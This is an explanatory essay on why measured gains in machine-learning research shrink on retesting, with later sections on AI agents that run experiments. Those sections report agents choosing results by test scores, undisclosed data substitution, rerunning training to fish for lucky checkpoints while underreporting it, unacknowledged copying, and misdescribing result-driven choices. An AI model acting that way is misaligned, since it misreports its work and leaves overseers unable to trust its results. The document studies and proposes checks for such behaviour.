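Suppose researchers collect prompt tricks meant to push a model toward a certain answer. They compare each trick with an ordinary prompt on 100 questions and count it as working if it does better on at least 53. A useless trick does better on half the questions on average, so about 31 of every 100 useless tricks would reach 53 by luck. If the researchers repeated the test on another model, about 21 of those 31 would fail.

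The researchers might conclude that tricks rarely carry over from one model to the next, when none of them had ever worked. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. To find out whether the new model made any difference, they would also have to retest the 31 tricks on the old model with 100 new questions. A stricter threshold would also help, since a useless trick reaches 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time.

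## What happened when winning methods were tested again

Suppose the invented team tests mechanism 17 again and its gain falls from 0.022 to 0.008. The drop could come from luck in the first measurement, a better learning rate for the baseline, or a move to a larger model for both methods. Retesting with new seeds and fresh data corrects only for luck. Researchers have retested winning methods with new seeds and data, with better-tuned baselines, and with larger models, so we can roughly compare the causes.

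### What self-improving loops report and what they gain

Hu and Tang measured luck most directly, using loops in which language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model receives four of its mistakes and writes four new versions of the instruction. The best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher on a small set of selection questions, which stays the same for all 20 rounds. Hu and Tang then scored the surviving instructions on the 600 held-out questions.

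The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They classified bank customers' queries (Banking77), sorted questions by the kind of answer required (TREC), and solved school math problems (GSM8K).

In the exploratory runs, the mistakes came from the selection set, so a larger set both gave the model more to learn from and improved the measurement. The planned runs took the mistakes from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the measurement. Of the 336 planned runs, 288 compared nine versions of the loop on four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds each. The other 48 used a larger model to write the new instructions.

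| Hypothesis | Result of the planned runs |
|---|---|
| H1: Real gains are larger with 256 selection questions than with 16 | Larger by 10.5 and 6.4 points on TREC for the two models; larger by 1.6 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 2.2 |
| H2: The gap between a loop's own score and its held-out accuracy is smaller with 256 questions | Smaller by 14.7 to 15.9 points in three settings, and by 10.5 on Banking77 (p = 0.058) |
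| H3: Loops with 16 questions lose accuracy on Banking77 | A loss of 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7 |
| H4: Discounting measured gains with figures from a pilot works better than adopting any improvement | Worse by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.1 |
| H5: Choosing on half the questions and confirming on the other half works better than adopting any improvement | Worse by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.2 |

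H2 concerns how far readers can trust a loop's own record. The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the loops with 16 questions recorded an average improvement of 12.5 points while their held-out accuracy fell slightly.

H3 tested whether the exploratory loss on Banking77 would replicate, and it did not. This is not very surprising, because the original loss had a p-value of 0.20, and alarming results can arise by chance just as impressive ones can.

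The results for H4 and H5 are less intuitive, because both rules guard against luck. However, 16 questions are too few for a strict rule. Hu and Tang also tried a standard significance test, which adopted only two rewrites in eight runs of the smaller model on TREC. Adopting any improvement led to 22 changes, four of them harmful. The test avoided the harmful changes but also rejected most of the useful ones, and its loops ended 7.4 points lower. Confirming a winner therefore makes the reported gain more accurate, but confirming at every step can make the search worse.

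#### The same bias in other optimizers

Hu and Tang found similar exaggeration in GEPA, a published program that rewrites instructions in response to failures. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77 they implied 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. With 256 questions, the two figures differed by at most three points. (GEPA's inventors report results on separate test sets, so these figures don't undermine their published gains.)

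The larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but didn't detectably improve its final programs. One likely reason is that small sets take less computing per candidate, which left room for far more rewrites. The larger set had no such disadvantage with MIPROv2, which chooses from a fixed list of instructions, and it raised the real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

The exaggeration matters most when little improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang restarted the loops with a newer model and an already competent instruction. With 16 questions, the loops' reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. These results used four seeds per task, and the planned tests of the gap weren't significant. Hu and Tang then added four more seeds, but labeled the combined analysis exploratory because they had already seen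 the first results.

#### A 64-question audit

A small audit can correct the bias. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 questions uses on its candidates. Without the audit, the estimated gain was 10.8 points too high on average, and its typical error was 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points.

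An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2, so a single audit can expose a false gain of 20 points but can't reliably distinguish a gain of three points from none. Hu and Tang estimate that telling them apart would take a few hundred questions.

Their plan has weaknesses as a registration. It was a dated file in their own records, last changed 13 minutes before the first run, and an amendment's heading gives a time after the runs began. They tested the pooled results for H4 and H5 with a simpler method than planned, though the planned one leads to the same conclusions. They also found that 12 of the held-out TREC questions had exact duplicates among the questions available to the loops, but removing them barely changed the results. These problems could not plausibly produce a gap of 13 to 20 points, but they matter more for H4, where the p-value was 0.06.

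### Three finalists fell and three rose

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* compares two ways of searching for extra rewards that help an agent learn, such as a reward for picking up an object. One is random search, and the other is CMA-ES, which concentrates new candidates around the best earlier ones. Each method tried 120 candidates on two training tasks, with three seeds per task. The study then retested each method's top three candidates with ten fresh seeds per task. The score is the agent's average success rate during training, from 0 to 1.

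| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

All three CMA-ES finalists had beaten all three random-search finalists, but the order reversed completely on fresh seeds. The winner's curse explains why the CMA-ES scores fell. It may also explain why the random-search finalists were less affected, because CMA-ES candidates resemble one another and differences between them are more likely to be luck, whereas random candidates vary widely and the best may really be better. But the winner's curse can only lower finalists' scores on average, so it can't explain why three finalists'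 scores rose.

The study names two other possible causes but tests neither. The runs used different types of processor, which adds some noise, and the two groups of finalists received different fresh seeds. If the random-search group got easier seeds, all three of its finalists would have risen, so the three increases are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

In a later stage of the study, the researchers took the finalist with the best fresh score from each method (the second finalist for CMA-ES and the first for random search) and trained both on the same 20 new seeds per task. Averaged over the two training tasks, the CMA-ES finalist scored 0.593, down from 0.692 in the original search, and the random-search finalist scored 0.581, down from 0.610. Both drops are as expected from the winner's curse. The random-search finalist's fresh score of 0.632 was probably lucky too, since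 it was the highest of three.

A method with an inflated score can still be useful. On a task that neither search had used, the reward found by CMA-ES scored 0.457 and the one found by random search scored 0.298, a comparison the researchers had pre-registered (p = 0.00015). A hand-designed reward that used knowledge of the task scored 0.768.

The largest drop came when the researchers changed the environment by giving the agent an action that let it collect the extra reward directly. The CMA-ES reward's score on one training task fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Testing with new seeds in the original environment would not have revealed this weakness.

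### When the baseline was badly tuned

Some of the largest claimed gains in training language models have shrunk for reasons that have little to do with luck. Most developers use an optimizer called AdamW, and the inventors of rival optimizers have often claimed that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

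They searched thoroughly for each optimizer's best settings. Starting close to the settings its inventors used, they varied one setting at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For larger models, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with model size or amount of data, and for the largest models they predicted those values with a formula. To check the predictions, they ran the full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

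They calculated each speed-up by estimating how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Much of the difference from the published claims came from the settings used for AdamW. Many teams had copied them from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters, a gain as large as the biggest speed-up most of these teams had claimed.

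The best rivals' advantage also shrank as models grew. They were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved the average score on other tests. Wen and colleagues project from these trends that Muon, one of the strongest rivals, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, a size well beyond those they trained.

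New seeds would not have exposed the weak baseline, because AdamW would have had the same poor learning rate every time. Giving both methods identical settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Even careful tuning may not carry over to another team's software. The inventors of Sophia, another optimizer, had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate for AdamW unusually low. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

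#### An earlier case

*A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) had found the same problem with LARS and LAMB, two optimizers designed for very large batches. On a standard image-recognition task, LARS reached a median accuracy of 75.97% over 50 runs and met the target of 75.9% in 35 of them. After retuning, Nesterov momentum, a much older method, reached the same median and met the target in 34 runs. LAMB's inventors had claimed that Adam couldn't match it on a language task above a batch size of 16,384. Nado and colleagues got better results from Adam at the largest batch size, 65,536.

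They also showed that the winner of a comparison can depend on which optimizer's learning-rate schedule both use. They tested two shapes for the early part of the schedule. LARS scored 75.97% with the first and 75.69% with the second, while Nesterov momentum scored 75.79% and 75.92%.

Part of LARS's success came from details its users had added to the training program, such as exempting certain parameters from a penalty on large values. Nado and colleagues found these details in public code and used them with the older method too. They don't claim that either optimizer is better, because more tuning would probably improve both.

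Matched tuning hasn't settled the ranking of newer optimizers. Wen and colleagues discuss another team's benchmark in which Mars, a variant of AdamW, beat Muon, the opposite of their own result. They attribute the disagreement mostly to that team's much smaller batches and partly to differences in tuning. Wen and colleagues also varied one setting at a time, which can miss a good combination. The evidence that claims of twofold gains were too high is much stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking of the newer optimizers.

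### Moving a winner to another team's model

A method can also fail because it depended on details of the program its inventors tested it in. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, in one shared program. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in that same program.

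Errors in rebuilding the methods are one possible explanation, but Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 methods, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct. Insufficient tuning is harder to rule out, because nearly every variant got the same settings. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change shouldn't need special settings. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard model's 2.182.

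Testing with fixed settings differs from matched tuning. It shows whether a change helps someone who drops it into an existing recipe, which is often what a developer wants to know, but not how good the change could be with its own tuning. Fixed settings also tend to favor the baseline, whereas the comparisons that Wen and colleagues criticized favored the new method. Disappointing results under fixed settings therefore overstate how much of the published gains was false.

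Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, scoring each by average accuracy on 12 tests. Three runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that. Two of the six remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, including HybridNorm, which changes how the model rescales its internal values. When they tried HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters, training broke down at about the same point with all three seeds. A lower learning rate might have prevented this, but they had decided against tuning each change separately.

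The other was Softpick, which changes how the model spreads its attention over earlier words and gained 0.9 points. The corrected p-values are too low because their calculation assumes that a noise estimate from three runs is exact. The best evidence for Softpick is that runs with two additional seeds also averaged 0.9 points above the baseline. Its gain was about the same at 3 billion parameters.

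All seven promising changes that completed training at the larger size still beat the baseline. Their average lead grew from 0.5 to 1.2 points, whereas the winner's curse would have made it shrink. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky baseline run would have increased all seven leads. The order of the seven also changed considerably, so the small runs were better at separating helpful changes from harmful ones than at picking the best.

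The choice of metric also mattered. Sigmoid Attention raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. A team that searched on loss alone would have thought this change nearly harmless.

### Giving the baseline another try

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails a problem may solve it on a second attempt. A useless repair can therefore look effective if researchers try it only on problems the model has just failed, because of regression to the mean.

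*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) describes the repair of a model with 122 billion parameters. Jha had removed three quarters of its specialized blocks, or experts, so that it would fit in less memory. The smaller model often got stuck repeating itself and ran out of space before answering. Jha repaired it by adding small trained corrections and restoring two experts in each layer. On 120 development programming problems, the repaired model solved 93 and the unrepaired one solved 84.

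Jha then found that rerunning a model rescued answers that had run out of space about as often as the repair did. Jha therefore let both models make up to three attempts in all whenever an answer started looping or ran out of space. Jha fixed the plan for the new comparison before either model saw the new problems.

| Problems | Lead of the repaired model (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 120 development problems | +10.8 | +3.3 to +18.3 |
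| 64 confirmation problems, two seeds | +6.2 | +0.8 to +13.3 |
| 130 final problems | +9.2 | +3.1 to +15.4 |

With extra attempts allowed for both models, the repaired model still solved more of the final problems than the unrepaired one, 116 to 104. Extra attempts alone had raised the unrepaired model's total from 89 to 104, a larger gain than the 12-problem gap between the models. If Jha had allowed extra attempts only for the repaired model, it would have led by 27 problems.

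The retest also changed the explanation of how the repair helped. Jha had set out to stop the loops, but the repair mainly reduced wrong answers in replies that had finished. After three attempts, wrong answers fell from 16 to 8, and unfinished loops fell from 9 to 4.

The drop from 10.8 to 9.2 points is well within the noise. A small drop is also what we would expect, since Jha had chosen between only two trained repairs. An earlier method, a weight edit that an AI model had designed using the development problems, did much worse when tested again. It had raised the number of development problems solved from 71 to 81 of 120, but on 124 other problems it lowered the number from 74 to 68. Luck may not be the only reason for the reversal, because Jha had also doubled the permitted answer length between the two tests.

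Jha gave both models the same number of attempts, although the repaired model took 1.7 times as long. The unrepaired model could have used that extra time for more attempts, so the repaired model's lead might be smaller if both had equal time. The result also covers only one model and one set of programming tests.

Comparing a method with simply making extra attempts matters even more when the method itself uses many attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, studied automatic searches for better harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the searches did no better than simple methods that used a comparable budget on the tasks directly, and the resulting harnesses helped little on new tasks. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, searching for a harness for each game beat a simpler search by 80%.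 Extra attempts therefore explain some of these gains, but not all.

### Fitting the examples that gave the feedback

Gains measured during development can shrink on new tasks even if nobody selects the best-scoring method. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had language models write a harness for ARC-AGI-3, play five development games with it, and revise the code twice. The researchers repeated this process 27 times and tested every version on 20 other games that had given the models no feedback. From the first version to the last, scores rose by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 points (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35) on the others.

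The winner's curse can't be the main cause, because Lehmann and Vahdati always compared the first version with the last, regardless of which had scored better. The two groups of games had also started with similar scores, 26.1 and 24.5. More likely, the models wrote code that suited the five games they had seen. New runs on those five games would not have revealed the problem.

Selection would have helped. In a later analysis, Lehmann and Vahdati picked the version with the highest development score from each of the 27 attempts. This raised the average gain on the other games to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. The chosen version's development score would have been inflated, but choosing it was still better than always keeping the latest version. They thought of this rule after seeing the data, so it still needs a fresh test.

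### Retesting whole benchmarks

A field can overfit a benchmark if many researchers keep whatever methods score well on it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and gains on the old tests corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If the earlier progress had come mostly from overfitting, the newest models should have lost much of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

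Some of the drop on ImageNet came from noise in the retest. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by how often people agreed with an image's label, but they estimated this rate from a limited number of people, so some images seemed easy only by chance. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, and only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

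Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues also found little overfitting in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They compared public and final scores in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants see their public scores during a competition and are ranked by their final scores at the end.

The sizes of the test sets help reconcile these results with those of Hu and Tang. Recht and colleagues studied models that researchers had compared on 50,000 ImageNet images, where an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. With 16 questions, the same accuracy has a standard error of about 11 points, so luck can affect the score far more.

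A leaderboard can still mislead if competitors hide their failed attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study.

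If 27 equally good versions had ratings with a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would be overrated by about 20 points on average. A rating based only on votes collected after that version was chosen would be unbiased.

### The causes compared

These studies use different scales and choose their cases for different reasons, so the effect sizes below show what can happen but not what is typical.

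| Source of inflation | Size where researchers measured it | Retest that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck on a small selection set | Reported gains 10.8 points too high on average with 16 questions, and 1.8 with 256 | Score the starting and final versions on unused questions |
| Luck with a few seeds | The chosen CMA-ES reward fell from 0.69 in the search to 0.59 | Train the chosen method again on new seeds |
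| A badly tuned baseline | Claimed speed-ups of up to 2 times became at most 1.4 | Tune both methods equally hard |
| Testing only small models | A speed-up of up to 1.4 times became about 1.1 | Repeat the comparison at a larger size |
| Extra attempts for one method only | Worth 15 of 130 problems to the unrepaired model | Give both methods the same attempts or the same budget |
| Fitting the development tasks | A gain of 8.4 points became 2.8 | Test on tasks that gave no feedback |
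| An exploit missing from the search | A score of 0.83 became 0.14 | Add the exploit to the environment and train again |
| Unreported private versions | Unknown without the full list; about two standard errors for the best of 27 equal versions | Publish every version, or collect new data for the chosen one |

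## When AI agents run the search and pick the result

The invented team spent three months on 40 mechanisms. Karpathy's autoresearch ran 700 experiments in two days, and at that pace an AI agent would try 40 in under three hours. Luck adds more to the winner's score in a longer search, but the increase is slow. The best of 700 equally good candidates scores about 3.1 standard deviations of the noise above the average, compared with 2.2 for the best of 40.

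The bigger change is that a program decides which result to report. Human teams make much of that decision in conversations that nobody writes down. An agent can leave a complete log of what it ran and the output it received, and researchers can rerun the same agent on different data to see what it would have chosen.

### Test scores that influence the choice

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a description of a research problem, run experiments and write a paper about them. Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems couldn't know the answers from their training data. Each example is a row of symbols with different shapes and colors, and a hidden rule decides whether the row is acceptable. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red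 fourth symbol. The systems had to develop a model to predict which rows the rule accepts.

Both systems rate their finished experiments and use the ratings to decide which one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues found that the rating step had access to the test scores, which turns the test set into a selection set. To measure the effect, they took five experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing groups that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on the training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the reversal.

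| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the highest test score about half the time, although that experiment was the worst on every other score. Agent Laboratory relied more on the other scores, but its choices also shifted. Each percentage comes from 200 choices, ten for each of the 20 projects, so it is less precise than if all the choices were independent, but the shifts are still far too large to be noise.

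The experiment doesn't show how much this habit inflates the scores in a paper. The inflation depends on the size of the test set. Luo and colleagues used 10,000 test examples. At that size, if five experiments each had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best test score would be too high by about half a percentage point. With 500 test examples, it would be too high by 2.4 points.

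In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so that even a perfect model should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with its own or used only part of it, and the resulting papers didn't always disclose this. It hadn't used the test labels in training. When it could see the best earlier scores, the share of its chosen benchmarks that came from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. But Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system picked whichever metric made its results look best.

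#### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether another language model, acting as an auditor, could detect four such faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, barely better than chance, and 74.0% when it also saw the logs and code. For the fault of choosing results by their test scores, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.0%, and the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

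Part of the overall improvement came from the experiment's design. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them. They planted data leakage by editing the code and logs, so the paper may have contained no sign of it. They always supplied the logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Even with all the material, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct. A human reviewer could use the warnings to decide where to look, but they are not reliable enough to reject papers automatically. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper an AI system produces.

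### Reruns as a source of lucky scores

Transcripts also exposed a problem in a study by Epoch AI, a research group. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a better method for post-training, a later stage of training that improves a language model's performance on tasks. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

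On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training slower, and some of the gain came from changes outside the task. Counting only the gain from changes within the task, at similar training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

The agents' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the scores, and Sol's didn't mention them.

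A careful team would also rerun a method, but it would average all the runs, whereas these agents benefited from the best ones. A reader who counts only the distinct ideas in a write-up will therefore underestimate the number of attempts.

Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or just inconsistent. The study covers only one research problem. Newer models did better on it, though they had probably seen the human paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of the human one, and didn't acknowledge the copying. More capable agents may therefore produce better methods without describing them more accurately.

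### New candidates or repeat measurements

An agent with a fixed budget has to choose between testing a promising candidate again and trying a new one. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, measured how language models make this choice in a simulated laboratory. Each of the 160,000 candidates is a string of four letters with a hidden true value. An agent gets 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and each reading has a random error of about 7%. Its score is the true value of the one candidate it names at the end. An agent running machine-learning experiments faces a similar choice between trying a new mechanism and running an old one again with another seed.

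Karim and Keon divided each agent's shortfall into two parts: the gap between the best candidate available and the best one the agent measured, and the gap between the best one it measured and the one it named as its result. They compared the agents with a simple rule that retests its current best candidate once a round and otherwise tries one-letter changes to it. The best possible score was 8.76.

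| | Share of measurements spent on repeats | Lost by not measuring better candidates | Lost by naming the wrong one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

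The five models got similar scores for different reasons. The first three in the table spent most of their budget on repeat measurements, so they estimated their candidates' performance accurately but tested too few candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored almost as well as the simple rule, but in 78% of its campaigns it picked a candidate it had measured only once, so that candidate's good result could have been luck.

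When Karim and Keon removed the noise entirely, the same three models still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats, so the repeats weren't a sign of caution about noise. Giving the models a list of ten untried candidates reduced this share by 18 to 31 percentage points, which suggests that they had lacked new candidates to try. Giving them a tidy summary of their earlier readings hardly changed the share.

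All five models ran without tools and with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. More capable agents might divide their budgets differently, although the three heavy repeaters' share of repeats was still well above the simple rule's in the tests that gave them more to work with.

#### A registered result that shrank

Before the main prompt experiment, Karim and Keon registered six comparisons, testing two prompt changes on each of the three models that repeated the most. One change replaced the list of readings with averages, and the other also told the model what rule to use for its final choice. Only one comparison was significant after a Holm correction. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.070 higher when it had the rule (corrected p = 0.0075).

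They then registered a repeat of this comparison on 120 new seeds. The gain was 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.052. The average score with the rule was 7.736 both times, but the score without it rose from 7.664 to 7.728, so the original gain had probably come mostly from bad luck in the comparison group. Registration and a strict correction had made a false positive unlikely, but only the new seeds showed that any effect was much smaller than it had looked.

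### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

Gelman and Loken's objection to many p-values is that they depend on what the researcher would have done with other data. Nobody can rerun a human researcher to find out, but an agent is a program. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, use this to correct an agent's p-value after it has searched freely through a dataset. Their method, selective replay, works as follows:

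1. The agent analyzes the full dataset from a fixed prompt. It reports one analysis, with its code and p-value.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data, often a tenth of its size. They draw without replacement, because duplicate records might change how the agent behaves.
3. They run the agent's finished code on each subsample. They call a subsample favorable if its p-value is at least as small as the original one, and unfavorable otherwise.
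4. They restart the agent with the same prompt on subsamples of both kinds. Each new run chooses its own analysis, commits to a description of it, and only then compares it with the original.
5. They calculate how often the agent chose the original analysis in each group, and use the two rates to correct the p-value.

If the reported p-value is u, and the agent chooses the same analysis at rate a on favorable subsamples and rate b on unfavorable ones, the corrected p-value is ua / (ua + (1 − u)b). When there is no real effect, a valid p-value is at most u in a fraction u of all datasets. The corrected p-value is the fraction with a p-value that small among only the datasets on which the agent would choose this analysis. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a equals b and the p-value stays the same.

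In one example, Gunsilius and colleagues gave an agent survey data from 46 countries and asked for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. The agent reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to hold the government responsible for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. It had compared six outcomes and chosen the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although it had earlier described the comparison in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

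In replays, the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones (6.4%). The corrected p-value is therefore about 0.030, so the finding remains significant at the 5% level, but the evidence is weaker than the agent reported.

#### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues also tested agents on simulated data from an employment program that had no effect on any outcome. Four recent models reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of datasets when asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna had the highest rate, with significant results in 97 of 99 datasets. After 640 replays per dataset, only 5.1% of its results were still significant, close to the 5% expected by chance. In data from three real economics studies with a fake or shuffled treatment, the rate of significant results fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

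Some of those results lost their significance because the method couldn't produce an answer. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, no replay chose the original analysis again, and Gunsilius and colleagues count such cases as not significant. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment fixed in advance. When the effect was 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%. A researcher who already knows what to test should therefore register that test instead of asking an agent to search.

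Agents often try to correct for their own searches, but not reliably. In a reanalysis of a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas selective replay gave 0.053. When Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the treatment and ran the agent 200 times, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252 analyses. An agent's count depends on the search it happened to run, and it leaves out the analyses the agent would have tried on other data.

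#### What it assumes and costs

The correction relies on several assumptions:

- The researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data and didn't change it in response to results.
- The records, or groups of records such as countries, are independent of one another. The method doesn't cover time series.
- The p-value would have been valid if the researcher had chosen the analysis in advance.
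- The agent's preference for favorable results is about as strong on the small subsamples as on the full dataset.
- The agent chooses the original analysis often enough for researchers to estimate both rates.
- The agent describes its analyses accurately and recognizes when two are the same.

Epoch's results make the last assumption harder to accept, though a stronger model can check the descriptions, as in Gunsilius and colleagues' minimum-wage example. A vague prompt such as "find me something interesting" makes repeat choices rare. Even in the employment simulation, the agent chose its original analysis again on only 10.1% of favorable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavorable ones. Replay also requires the same model and tools, which may not stay available. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of The AI Scientist v2's models because its developer had retired it.

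The main practical burden is the number of agent runs. The simulations used 240 or 640 replays per analysis, the immigration example used 1,000 and the minimum-wage example used 3,000. Running the finished code takes far less time than having the agent choose an analysis, by a factor of up to 157,000 in some experiments.

For most machine-learning searches, a confirmation run is a much better use of computing than selective replay. If an agent had carried out the invented team's sweep of 246 training runs, replaying it 1,000 times would take 246,000 training runs, while a confirmation run would take 20. The confirmation run would also give a new estimate of the gain, whereas selective replay corrects only the p-value and leaves the inflated estimate of 0.022 unchanged. Replay is more useful when nobody can collect new data, as with a historical survey.

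### Noise gates

A search system can also check its results as it goes by using a noise gate, a rule that keeps a change only if its gain is large compared with the variation between seeds. The system first runs the baseline with several seeds to measure that variation. It then sets a minimum gain and uses fresh seeds to retest any change that meets it. The NanoGPT speedrun's noise floor is a simple version of this.

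Suppose an agent tries 700 useless changes, and the baseline's average score is known exactly. If a change must beat that average by two standard deviations in a single run, about 16 will pass. The system then runs each of these with four fresh seeds and keeps it only if the new average is at least one standard deviation above the baseline. On average, 0.4 changes survive. The second stage adds about 64 runs, or 9%.

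Such a gate also blocks small improvements. A change with a true gain of one standard deviation has only about an 8% chance of passing both stages. Lowering the first threshold from two standard deviations to one would raise that chance to 25%, but about 111 useless changes would then need retesting.

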